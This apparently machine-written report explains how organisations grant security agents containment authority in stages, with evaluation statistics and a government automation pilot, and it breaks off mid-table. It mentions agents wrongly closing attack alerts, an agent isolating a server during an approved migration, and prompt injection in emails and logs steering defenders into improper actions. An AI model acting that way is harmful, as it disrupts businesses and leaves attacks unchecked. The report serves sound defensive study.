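# Handing Response Authority to Security Agents in Stages: Shadow Mode, Pre-Approved Actions and Approval Timeouts

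## Response authority and the steps by which it is delegated

Response authority is permission to change an organization's systems or accounts to contain an attack. In most companies it belongs to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches computers, networks and accounts for signs of intrusion. Some companies give it to an outside firm that does the same work under contract, a service called managed detection and response (MDR). The changes are mostly containment measures, such as cutting a device off from the network, disabling an account or blocking an address. Containment limits an attack in progress but does not repair the damage or reveal how the attacker got in.

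Software has held a little of this authority for decades. Antivirus programs, for example, quarantine files without approval. Security agents are newer and often built on a large language model. They can read an alert, collect evidence from several systems, reach a verdict and carry out a response. Teams need not permit everything an agent can do, and most grant permission in steps, for one kind of action at a time.

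### One alert, from detection to isolation

Suppose a program on an accountant's laptop starts rewriting and renaming several hundred files a minute shortly after two on a Saturday morning. Ransomware behaves this way when it encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. Monitoring software on the laptop detects the pattern and raises an alert.

An analyst then investigates which program is accessing the files, where it came from, who is logged in, whether other machines show the same activity, and whether the IT department has scheduled anything that would explain it. That last check is easy to skip. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed framework for governing automated cyber defense, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent sees mass file renaming on an application server, isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account it runs under.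 The renaming was part of an approved data migration, and the isolation disrupts a service customers use.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates several judgments that a tired analyst makes more or less at once: whether the events meet the criteria for declaring an incident, how severe and urgent it is, and which containment action to take. For the laptop, these come down to whether this is an attack and whether to disconnect the machine, and a person normally decides both.

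Isolating a device takes little work once someone has approved it. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, a manual page for its Defender security software, describes the procedure. An analyst with the right role opens the device's page, selects "Isolate device", types a comment and confirms. The device loses the network but keeps its link to the security service, the user sees a notice explaining what has happened, and the button changes to "Release from isolation". Ransomware may go on encrypting the device's own disk, but it can no longer reach shared drives or other people's machines.

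Microsoft describes an attack on a workstation at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a legitimate Windows tool fetched a malicious program. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender selected isolation at 09:25:02, started it at 09:25:16 and completed it at 09:25:28. The response took 128 seconds without any action by an analyst, and 102 of those seconds passed before Defender selected isolation. This is a vendor's account of a success, but it suggests that isolating a machine takes seconds and that nearly all the delay in a response comes before that step.

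### Investigating, closing and containing

An agent working on the laptop alert could hold three different permissions: to investigate, to close the alert, and to contain.

Investigation only involves reading, so an agent that chooses its own queries may be very good at it and still have no power over any system. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents in IT operations, notes that a read-only investigator can become more capable without gaining any authority to write, while a crude controller with no diagnostic ability can have authority to execute one pre-approved action. A bad investigation misleads whoever decides next, but does not itself stop or break anything.

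Closing an alert changes no system, but it marks the alert as harmless, and nobody looks at it again. If an agent wrongly closes the laptop alert, the encryption continues, the analysts' queue looks clean, and nobody complains. If the agent wrongly contains the laptop, which security teams call a false positive and this report calls false containment, the accountant cannot work and phones the help desk almost at once. The team can then release the laptop. False containment usually means hours of lost work, which can be expensive if the machine was a server.

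*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models on sorting security alerts in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The detection stage had found 39 of the run's 73 attacks. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed genuine alerts, leaving 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert in the analysts' queue.

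Canale then tied responses to the model's verdicts. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated team contained 32 attacks at a median of 28.7 minutes and handled 76 reviews a day. Under the automatic policy, the model isolated a machine or account immediately if it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alert if its verdict was "benign", and passed the rest to a person. Reviews fell to 6 a day and the median time to 8.9 minutes, but only 17 attacks were contained. The model took 16 containment actions a day, 2 of them against legitimate activity, such as an engineer working on an outage, for a precision (the share of actions that were correct) of roughly 88%. When the confidence threshold was raised to 95%, it took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrong.

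The 28.7 minutes partly reflects an assumed distribution of human delays. The comparison is still useful because the automatic policy handed over both closing alerts and containing attacks. Two wrongful isolations a day would have shown up in the help desk's log, but nothing would have revealed the drop from 32 contained attacks to 17. Canale counts the attacks that the model closed as part of the tradeoff for speed. Many teams do keep a person on closures. In a survey for *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) by Prophet Security, which sells such agents, 57% of respondents required human review of every AI verdict before closure.

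### The steps

Response authority is delegated separately for each action class, meaning a kind of action on a kind of target under stated conditions. An example is "Isolate a staff laptop after a high-confidence ransomware detection." "Respond to ransomware" is too broad to be an action class because it would cover both the accountant's laptop and the payroll server. For each class, an agent can be at one of five steps.

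In shadow mode, the agent makes decisions on live cases and logs them, but they take no effect and analysts do not see them. Vendors often call this audit mode. For example, the agent might conclude at 02:11 that a laptop has ransomware and write "isolate" in the log. The laptop stays online unless the analyst on call independently decides to isolate it. Someone later compares the two decisions. Hiding the agent's decisions prevents them from influencing the analysts, but how much the comparison can establish depends on how many real attacks occur during the trial. The practice is older than language models. Administrators have long run web firewalls in a detection-only mode, which logs the requests a rule would have blocked but lets them through. Sign-in policies have a similar report-only setting, which records who would have been locked out.

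In recommend-only mode, the agent proposes an action to a person, who decides and acts. When the analyst opens the alert, she finds the evidence already collected and a suggestion to isolate the laptop, but she has to isolate it herself. The team saves investigation time but can no longer cleanly compare her decisions with the agent's, because hers are no longer independent.

When each action needs approval, the agent prepares the isolation, sends a request to the analyst's phone and isolates the machine if she agrees. The analyst still makes the decision, as before, but the agent now holds working credentials for isolating machines, and only the approval check prevents it from using them on its own. The team also has to decide in advance what happens if she is asleep and the request times out.

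*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, draws on older automation research to argue that people who supervise a system that is usually right, including experts, stop checking it. It proposes that analysts record their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation. By its test, a reviewer who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing the machine's recommendations.

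With pre-approved action classes, a person authorizes certain responses before an incident occurs. For example, the head of security may agree that the agent can isolate any staff laptop on a high-confidence ransomware detection. When such a detection occurs weeks later, the agent isolates the laptop and notifies the analyst, who can release it if she knows better. If the same alert came from the payroll server, which is not in the pre-approved set, the agent would have to ask first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* presents this as the answer to decisions that are too fast for any person. Someone accountable sets the bounds in advance. The agent needs approval for any action outside them, and if the action cannot wait for approval, the agent cannot take it.

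The step that gives the agent the most authority is action with review afterwards, in which the agent chooses among many responses on its own judgment. It isolates the laptop, disables the accountant's account and blocks the address that the program contacted, and on Monday a reviewer reads the record or a sample of such records. Review can reverse a mistake and lead to narrower authority, but it cannot prevent the mistake. The line between this step and pre-approval is blurred in practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* puts advance limits and later audit on a single level, and Kang and colleagues require a review after every high-impact action that an organization has authorized in advance. The two steps differ mainly in how much a person decided beforehand. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample of well-bounded actions will catch more errors than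 approving each one, but it reports no experiment testing this hypothesis.

Because the steps apply to action classes, one agent can be at several steps at once. An agent that isolates laptops without asking may need approval to isolate servers, may only recommend disabling an executive's account, and may still be in shadow mode for blocking whole network segments. *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026), which draws on experience in company security teams, describes a similar progression by alert type. An agent starts in shadow mode and gains authority for one alert type only when its accuracy on that type passes a threshold fixed in advance. An agent can also move back down a step. In an example from Kang and colleagues, an agent that normally contains threats by itself returns to proposing actions whenever its information about scheduled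 changes is missing or out of date, which is the safeguard needed in the case of the migrating server.

Most proposals sort actions by how easily someone can undo them, but they sometimes disagree on the result. Badlani would leave the decision to isolate production machines (those that run live services) to humans. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would let an agent isolate them within limits set in advance, wherever the organization has tested automatic restoration. Both can be right because, as Badlani points out, reversibility depends on the environment as well as the action. Revoking a password or key is trivial to undo where a system issues a new one automatically, but hardly reversible where a replacement takes a support ticket and two business days.

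### Why teams widen authority, and why they hesitate

The main argument for letting agents act without waiting for approval is speed. Security companies track "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026) reported containment times of 4 minutes with automation and 16 hours by hand.

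The 16-hour figure comes from ReliaQuest, which sells the automation. Its announcement gives the figure once as an upper limit and once as an average, and the figure covers all of containment, not just the wait for approval. The gap is still far too large for these caveats to explain. An on-call analyst who takes half an hour to wake up, read the evidence and approve is too late to stop the average intruder. Automation can also be too slow, as QNET's 128-second response would have been against the 27-second intrusion.

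Some responses are delayed before anyone is asked to approve them. SANS, a security training organization, describes a July 2026 intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in which alerts fired over a weekend but were rated too low in severity to page anyone on call. Permission to isolate would have helped only if it had covered low-severity alerts, and teams are least willing to grant it for those.

A mistaken containment is visible and can be traced to whoever allowed it, which weighs against letting agents act quickly. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Paul Nguyen, co-founder of the security startup Permiso, says "you take down the CEO's email, you're worried about getting fired". If ransomware spreads while a request sits unanswered, there is at least an attacker to blame. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which presents a design for a security agent, lists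 what security chiefs ask before they authorize one, and the list does not include detection accuracy. They ask what consequences false positives will have, whether the team can reverse an action, whether it can test containment safely beforehand, whether the audit trail will satisfy compliance rules, and when a human must step in.

The fear is about blast radius as well as careers. Blast radius is how much of the business a wrong action could affect, and it can be much larger than the action's name suggests. Microsoft warns that isolating a server that runs its Hyper-V software cuts off every virtual machine hosted on it, and that devices on networks with web proxies may be unable to recover from full isolation. Labeling "isolate" as reversible therefore doesn't give an agent enough information to use it safely.

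NIST suggests that organizations consider automating some containment, such as moving a compromised device to an isolated network, but recommends that incident handlers keep the ability to choose and perform containment manually.

In the survey behind Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 70% of security professionals said that AI in their SOC could act with human approval. Another 14% said that it could act independently, including some remediation, and 13% said that it only made recommendations. Independent action was reported by 18% of security chiefs but only 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace, which sells autonomous response, suggests that executives overestimate what their organizations have deployed. Part of the gap may also come from the question, which asked for one level of autonomy for the whole SOC, even though a team might let an agent quarantine files alone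 but require approval before acting on a server.

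## What a shadow trial can and cannot show

Before a team lets an agent isolate machines without asking, someone has to judge whether the agent's decisions are good enough. The usual evidence is a shadow trial, in which the agent runs in shadow mode for weeks or months. The results are easy to misread because most alerts are harmless and real attacks are few.

At a hypothetical company, monitoring software raises about 400 alerts a month on staff workstations, and about 20 of them turn out to be real attacks. The company is considering an agent that would isolate a workstation whenever the agent concludes that an attack is under way. For now, the agent runs in shadow mode.

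### What the team records

The team keeps one record per alert. For the accountant's laptop, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The alert, each search the agent ran and what it returned | Separates a reasoned verdict from a guess |
| Proposed action | Isolate the laptop, 93% confident | The decision on trial |
| Time of proposal | 02:11 | Shows how much sooner the agent would have acted |
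| Agent version | Model, instructions and tools | Ties the result to one configuration |
| Analyst's decision | Isolate, 02:44, with a reason | The comparison |
| Later verdict | Real attack, settled nine days later | The standard for judging both |

The model's searches matter as much as its verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of organizing a language model's investigation of an alert. When the model's searches returned no records, four of the five closed at least 88% of the alerts that came from real attacks. The model often treated an empty result as grounds for closing the alert, even though it shows only that one search found nothing. A team that logs only verdicts could not detect this pattern.

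When the agent and the analyst disagree, a reviewer who did not handle the alert settles the case. She sees the evidence and both decisions without knowing which came from the agent. Waiting a week or two before the review helps, because by then someone has asked the laptop's owner what happened and examined the suspicious program. Some cases will stay undecided, and the team should report how many, because leaving them out can make a mediocre record look clean.

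The reviewer also needs a random sample of the cases on which the agent and the person agreed, because both can call an attack benign, and a review of disagreements alone would miss it. In a study by Tsegai and colleagues, all five approaches missed 26 of the 225 alerts from real attacks. Those approaches shared one underlying model, so they probably had more blind spots in common than an agent and a person would.

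### Agreement rate and kappa

After two and a half months, the company has 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real attacks. Suppose the analysts classify every alert correctly. An agent that labels every alert "benign" will agree with them 95% of the time and miss all 50 attacks. The agreement rates that vendors publish for their triage agents are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the alerts were attacks.

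Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for the agreement two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them chooses each answer:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If an agent always answers "benign" and the analysts do so 95% of the time, both would answer "benign" by chance in 1.00 × 0.95 = 95% of cases. They never both answer "attack", so total chance agreement is 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0.

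An agent that would isolate 40 of the 50 attacked machines and 10 legitimate ones agrees with the analysts on 980 alerts, or 98%. The agent and the analysts each label 5% of alerts "attack" and 95% "benign", so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.79. The agreement rate is only three points higher for this fairly good agent than for a useless one, while kappa rises from 0 to 0.79.

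Kappa still treats a missed attack and a wrongful isolation as the same kind of disagreement. Three quite different agents can all agree with the analysts 98% of the time:

| Agent | Attacks caught, of 50 | Legitimate machines isolated | Agreement rate | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 | none to measure |
| Cautious | 30 | 0 | 98% | 0.74 | 100% |
| Middling | 40 | 10 | 98% | 0.79 | 80% |
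| Eager | 50 | 20 | 98% | 0.82 | 71% |

The eager agent has the highest kappa, but it would cut off 20 innocent employees. The cautious agent would cut off none, but it leaves 20 attacks to the analysts. If the analysts will keep working every alert, the cautious agent may be the better candidate for response authority, because its misses leave the company no worse off than it is now. If the agent will also close alerts, those 20 misses become the main danger. The team has to look at the counts and decide which error it can tolerate.

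The same problem appears in published results. One approach that Tsegai and colleagues tested ran three separate investigations of each alert and took the majority verdict. It sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts, and its published rates imply that it was right on about 90% of all alerts, but it dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts. Dismissing every alert would have been right 82% of the time. The model was GPT-4.1, which is old by now, but with any model, high overall accuracy can hide missed attacks when most alerts are harmless.

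### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose the agent proposes 60 isolations in the first quarter of the trial, and the reviewer finds that all of them were responses to real attacks. That is encouraging, but an agent that is wrong once in every 100 proposals would also get 60 in a row right more than half the time.

The useful calculation runs the other way, from the clean record to the worst error rate that could plausibly have produced it. If the agent is wrong on a share p of its proposals, and the cases are independent, the chance that n proposals in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out values of p that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

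(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when no one in a trial was observed to have a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for these researchers, adds that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. Likewise, a security team will find few errors if its reviewer spends only two minutes on each case.

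For 60 clean cases the bound is 3/60, or 5%. At 20 isolations a month, the company could still have one wrongful isolation every month. That may be tolerable for some actions, such as isolating a laptop that the help desk can release within the hour. A company that widens an agent's authority after one clean quarter implicitly accepts this bound. To lower the bound to 1%, or about one wrongful isolation every five months, the company needs 300 clean cases, which takes 15 months.

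A single mistake makes the trial much longer. One error in 60 cases raises the bound to about 8%, and the company would then need roughly 475 cases, nearly two years' worth, to bring it below 1%.

Changing the denominator can make the same record look better. In that quarter the company also had about 1,140 harmless alerts, and the agent didn't propose isolation for any of them. The rule of three puts the wrongful isolation rate below 3/1,140, or 0.26% of harmless alerts. That limit looks far stricter than 5%, but at 380 harmless alerts a month it again works out to one wrongful isolation a month.

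Commercial deployments tend to move faster than this. UnderDefense's *Deploying an AI SOC* (2026), a vendor's walkthrough, allots weeks 4 to 8 to running the agent beside the analysts. At the invented company, that would yield about 20 proposed isolations. Even if all of them were correct, the team could not rule out an error rate of up to about 14%. UnderDefense uses those weeks largely for tuning and keeps a human checkpoint on destructive actions afterwards, so it needs less evidence from the trial than a team granting full authority would.

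UnderDefense also recommends running each test case between 5 and 15 times, because a language model may answer the same case differently from one run to the next. This is a sensible way to measure the agent's consistency, but it doesn't increase the number of cases for the rule of three, so 20 cases run 15 times each still count as 20.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that alerts are independent. If one phishing email infects 15 laptops and the agent correctly isolates all of them, that is evidence of one good judgment, not 15. Tsegai and colleagues used 225 attack alerts, of which 220 came from two kinds of scanning. Counting incidents instead of alerts is better, but it makes the trial even longer.

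### Rare actions and pooled records

Fifteen months is awkward for workstations, but for rarer actions the wait becomes absurd. With invented but plausible volumes for the same company:

| Action class | Proposals | Time to a 5% bound | Time to a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a workstation | 20 a month | 3 months | 15 months |
| Disable an ordinary account | 5 a month | 1 year | 5 years |
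| Isolate a server | 1 a month | 5 years | 25 years |
| Disable an administrator's account | 1 a quarter | 15 years | 75 years |

The actions with the largest blast radius are usually also the rarest, so a shadow trial yields the least evidence about those where a mistake would do the most damage. No team will wait 25 years to collect enough cases, and the agent would have changed by then.

Pooling the classes can hide how little a trial shows about one of them. Suppose the agent has 300 clean proposals, 285 for workstations and 15 for servers. The pooled upper bound on its error rate is 1%, but the 15 server cases alone are consistent with error rates of up to 18%. The pooled bound is valid for the mixture, but it would apply to servers only if the agent judged servers and workstations equally well, which the trial was meant to test.

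Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, found large differences of this sort when they tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated cloud incidents. The agent correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms overall and 82.7% of those about misconfigurations, such as storage left open to the public. It rejected only 47.8% of those about malicious file execution, the category closest to the accountant's laptop, so it mistook just over half of the harmless cases for attacks. Begimher and colleagues attribute this weaker performance to limited logging of what happens inside individual machines. A company that let the agent isolate machines because of the overall figure would be relying on skill the agent had shown with other kinds of incident.

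### When the analysts are wrong

Real analysts make mistakes, unlike the perfect judges assumed in the kappa example. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases drawn from its own alarms. The analysts correctly separated real problems from false alarms in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence correlated with the quality of the explanations. Some analysts complained of missing information even though they had all the necessary tools.

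The study is small, and its conclusions are limited to one SOC. Analysts don't do much better in larger samples, though. Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational data that experienced analysts detect 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. In a Microsoft experiment on suspicious emails, described below, analysts working without AI caught 79% of the malicious ones, and more than half of the emails they flagged were harmless.

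If analysts are right 83% of the time, a perfect agent will agree with them 83% of the time. A team that treats agreement as accuracy would mark the agent down for the analysts' mistakes, and an agent that had learned to copy those mistakes would score higher. Scoring both the agent and the analysts against the later verdict avoids this. It also gives the company a fairer standard than perfection, since an agent that wrongly isolates 5% of its targets may still do better than the people now doing the job.

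Reviewers disagree as well. The engineers who labelled cases for Begimher and colleagues agreed on 94.2% of verdicts (kappa 0.87) and settled the rest by discussion. Reviewers find it harder to agree on the reasons. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), a study of automated alert classification, two SOC experts independently marked which events in a sequence mattered. Their markings were identical in about 40% of the sequences and had little in common in about 20%. Having a second reviewer label a sample of cases would show the company how much of the agent's apparent error is really uncertainty about the right answer. The company should also be wary of basing the conditions of an action class on analysts' stated reasons alone.

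### Blind and visible designs

Shadow mode hides the agent's proposals from analysts to guard against automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. Researchers distinguish errors of commission (following bad advice) from errors of omission (missing a problem the system failed to flag). An analyst who sees the agent's proposal can make either error, and the trial's log would record both as agreement.

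*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the best measurement among security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product. He randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, which sorted queues of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The control group received the emails in random order and was told nothing about AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons and knew roughly how often it was right. A third received the emails in the agent's order of priority without being told that an agent had set it.

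The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some. He changed the agent's verdict on some malicious emails to "not malicious" and attached a plausible justification. He created false alarms in a similar way, and each queue contained one error of each kind.

Of the analysts who saw the agent's false "not malicious" verdict, 46% missed the malicious email, compared with 17% of the control group. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of those who saw the verdict made the same mistake, compared with 48% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts do not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That may be right, but with about 50 people in each group and one planted false alarm apiece, the experiment could not rule out an effect of 20 percentage points. Accepting a false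 "malicious" verdict is also the error that matters most for containment, because it corresponds to approving the isolation of an uncompromised machine.

The effect on missed attacks would badly distort a visible trial. Suppose the company's agent wrongly calls 12 real attacks benign in a quarter. If the company's analysts behaved like Bono's control group, they would catch about 10 of the 12, and those cases would reach the reviewer as disagreements. If they could see the agent's verdicts and behaved like the second group, they would catch only 6 or 7, and the agent would look better because fewer of its mistakes reached the reviewer. The size of the effect might differ between emails and workstation alerts, but there is little reason to expect it to vanish.

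How the agent presents its reasons may also matter. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort alerts with four styles of AI explanation. Plain-language reasons were the fastest to read, but participants, especially novices, sometimes accepted them uncritically. Participants were right 71% of the time with plain-language reasons and 82% of the time when they saw a confidence bar first and could ask for the reasons. Every participant saw AI recommendations, so the study cannot show how they would have done alone.

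*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that analysts commit to a decision before they see the agent's, which is a compromise between the two designs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews this research before applying it to language models, reports that committing first reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated from tissue images whether the share of tumor cells was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They switched sides in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Committing first is useful in a shadow trial because the log then holds both decisions, and the first is still independent.

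A company can also measure how much seeing the agent's proposals sways its own analysts. After a blind period, it shows the proposals on a randomly chosen half of the alerts and keeps hiding them on the rest. If analysts agree with the agent on 90% of the hidden half and 97% of the visible half, the seven extra points come from seeing the proposal. The company can use only the hidden half to evaluate the agent, but it can use the visible half to see how much protection human approval would give later.

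The effect may also run against the agent, since analysts who distrust it may overrule it when it is right. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), most of the SOC practitioners studied rejected language models for core decisions such as incident analysis, and over-reliance was a central concern. Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025) and found that they preferred tasks done wholly by people or wholly by machines to shared tasks. Research on trust in automation within security operations is still limited, as Malamas and Koutras point out in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, so a local measurement is more useful than a general estimate.

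### Effects that appear only when the agent acts

A shadow trial tests the agent's decisions to isolate machines, but it cannot show the effects of isolating them, however long it runs. For example, a workstation might run an undocumented script that the payroll department depends on every Thursday. A reviewer reading the log would not know about the script. The agent could be right to propose isolating that workstation, and doing so could still stop the payroll.

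Containment can also change the attack. Freshfields' *Take action in response*, guidance from a law firm, warns that some attacks do further damage when contained, so disconnecting a machine does not guarantee that the harm has ended. CrowdStrike's advice on recovering from intrusions says that containing a threat can conflict with preserving evidence and that hasty password resets can worsen a disruption. A shadow trial's log cannot show any of these harms because the agent does not carry out the actions it proposes.

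Attackers also adapt, but an intruder learns nothing from an agent in shadow mode. Once the agent starts isolating machines, the intruder can work out what triggers it and stay below that level. In *Why Autonomous Enforcement Must Earn Authority*, Simon Morley, founder of the network defense company NullRabbit, lists this among the ways autonomous defense can fail. He adds that if an intruder is already present while the agent is learning what normal traffic looks like, the agent may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

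An intruder may also try to trick the agent into acting against its owner. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four leading models of the time on simulated incidents in which some emails and logs contained hidden instructions meant to steer the defender. Crude commands rarely worked, but instructions written to fit the context led to improper actions in 15–25% of episodes, depending on the model. An intruder gains nothing by tricking an agent into isolating the wrong server while the agent can't isolate any, so a shadow record may contain no such attempts. They become worthwhile once the company grants the agent authority.

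Morley nevertheless thinks that a good enough shadow record shifts the burden of proof. He argues that if the log shows the agent would have stopped attacks that got through while people deliberated, keeping people in the loop is negligent. The log shows that the agent reached the right verdict sooner, but the company can only infer whether isolation at 02:11 would have stopped the attack and how much it would have disrupted the business, because the log contains only what happened without it. Morley's argument is strongest for actions whose effects the company already knows well from years of doing them by hand, which probably include isolating staff laptops.

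### When the agent changes

A shadow record describes one version of an agent, and 15 months is a long time to keep a language model unchanged. Barnes tested four models on 40 episodes each, with the same tools, instructions and kind of incident. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they differed in how often they also took wrong containment actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one in 45% of episodes, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. GPT-5.2 first acted at about step 4 of 15 on average, and Sonnet 4.5 at about step 11.

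These simulations used models from late 2025, so their error rates are not estimates for current products. The differences between the models still matter, because a company that came to trust one model and then switched to another could keep the same detection skill but lose the restraint that response authority depends on.

An agent's results depend on its workflow as well as its model. Tsegai and colleagues rebuilt the investigation around GPT-4.1 so that one agent proposed a verdict, another challenged it, and a third judged between them and required stronger evidence before closing an alert. On the same alerts, missed attacks fell from 40.4% under the best earlier approach to 3.1%, while the share of alerts sent to analysts rose to 18.4%. A much smaller model did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 with this workflow. The instructions therefore mattered far more than the model, roughly the reverse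 of what Barnes found. A team therefore can't tell from the description of an update how much of its old record still applies.

The company should keep the same version throughout the trial and run any new version beside it in shadow mode before switching. It can also run its saved cases through the new version. If the two versions make the same proposals on 298 of 300 saved cases, the reviewer can concentrate on the other two, and most of the old record is still some evidence of how the new version will perform. If they differ on 40, the count of trial cases should start again.

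### Replays, planted attacks and a limited live rollout

Replaying recorded incidents gives a team cases faster than waiting for new ones. Tsegai and colleagues fed four days of recorded activity into a working security system with its original timestamps, gave the agent one alert at a time, and let it search the surrounding records. They kept the correct answers hidden until scoring. Begimher and colleagues rebuilt the cloud environments of 129 past incident patterns and carried out the attacks again. They used a language model to generate variations, and security engineers rejected about 15% of these as unrealistic or as having too little evidence. This produced 794 cases, but for the rule of three they count as closer to 129, because variations on a pattern share its difficulties.

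Replays also contain a different mix of attacks and false alarms than live work, which can make precision look much better than it will be. The agent that Begimher and colleagues tested detected 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. Attacks made up 475 of their 794 cases, so about 84% of the cases it flagged were real. At the invented company, where only 50 of 1,000 alerts are attacks, the same rates would produce about 49 correct isolations and 253 wrong ones, for a precision of 16%. A team can use the detection and rejection rates from a replay, but has to recompute precision for its own mix of alerts.

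A recorded attack cannot respond to the agent either, so if the agent isolates a machine halfway through, the recorded attacker carries on. Barnes's simulator partly solves this because its attacker advances unless the agent contains it, but that attacker follows a fixed sequence from phishing email to stolen data and can do little that is unexpected.

Planted attacks test the agent in the company's own environment. Staff or contractors stage an intrusion without telling the analysts on duty. The testers know the right answer in advance because they planned the attack. UnderDefense does something similar during setup, using a tool it calls "Ransomware Monkey" to imitate an attacker and check that the alarms go off. The method is most valuable for rare action classes. A company that sees one server attack a month can stage ten in a week, if it varies them enough to count as separate cases.

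Staged attacks measure only misses. To estimate false containment, the team has to plant harmless activity that looks like an attack, such as a bulk file migration, a vulnerability scan or an administrator working at an odd hour. Begimher and colleagues built their false alarms from legitimate administration and automated software releases that resembled intrusions. The planted activity also has to look like real work, since an agent that can recognize a test may behave differently.

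Only a live rollout can show what happens when the agent acts, and it can start small. The company might let the agent isolate the IT department's laptops during working hours, with someone ready to release them. If those laptops account for a tenth of the alerts, the agent will act about twice a month, which is far too rarely to estimate its error rate. But six isolations in a quarter can still show that released machines fail to reconnect to the company's network, or that the notice to users sends them to a help desk whose staff know nothing about the isolations.

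Some of this can be tested without an attack. The company can isolate 300 healthy laptops for five minutes each, with their owners' consent, and record what breaks. These drills test the effects of isolation separately from the agent's judgment, and they take days rather than the silent trial's 15 months.

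## Automatic blocking of shared threat indicators in US state and local government

A security team can sometimes let software act before its judgment is proven reliable, provided that a mistake would harm almost nobody. Several US state and local governments did this in 2020 with threat indicators, which are technical traces of an attack such as an internet address, a domain name, or a file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents that identifies the file). A government that sees an attack can share the indicators so that others can block them before the attacker reaches their networks.

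The nonprofit Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) led the pilot with a 2019 grant from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* lists the participants as Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas, Maricopa County in Arizona, and the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which distributes threat information to state and local governments. APL announced the pilot in July 2020 and its results that December. Participation grew to 16 states, cities and large counties over the year, according to StateScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states' response times to minutes*.

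The software was much simpler than a language-model agent. It followed fixed workflows to look up an indicator, score it and tell a firewall to block it, so the limits on its authority were written in code.

### Weighing benefit against regret

The pilot grew out of Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), a project that the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency began in 2014. Johns Hopkins APL's *What is Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD)?* explains that the project connected security products from different vendors so that software could carry out an organization's own procedures. People would plan and approve responses instead of performing each one. Johns Hopkins APL (2020) reported that in earlier work with critical infrastructure industries, response times fell from 11 hours to 10 minutes, and some pre-approved responses took one second.

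Many organizations were still uneasy about letting software change their networks. Johns Hopkins APL's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) points out that they let antivirus vendors do so every day without knowing how the vendors reach their decisions. The laboratory proposed sorting responses by how much good they would do, which depends largely on whether the threat is confirmed, and by how much they might disrupt the organization's own work.

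| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
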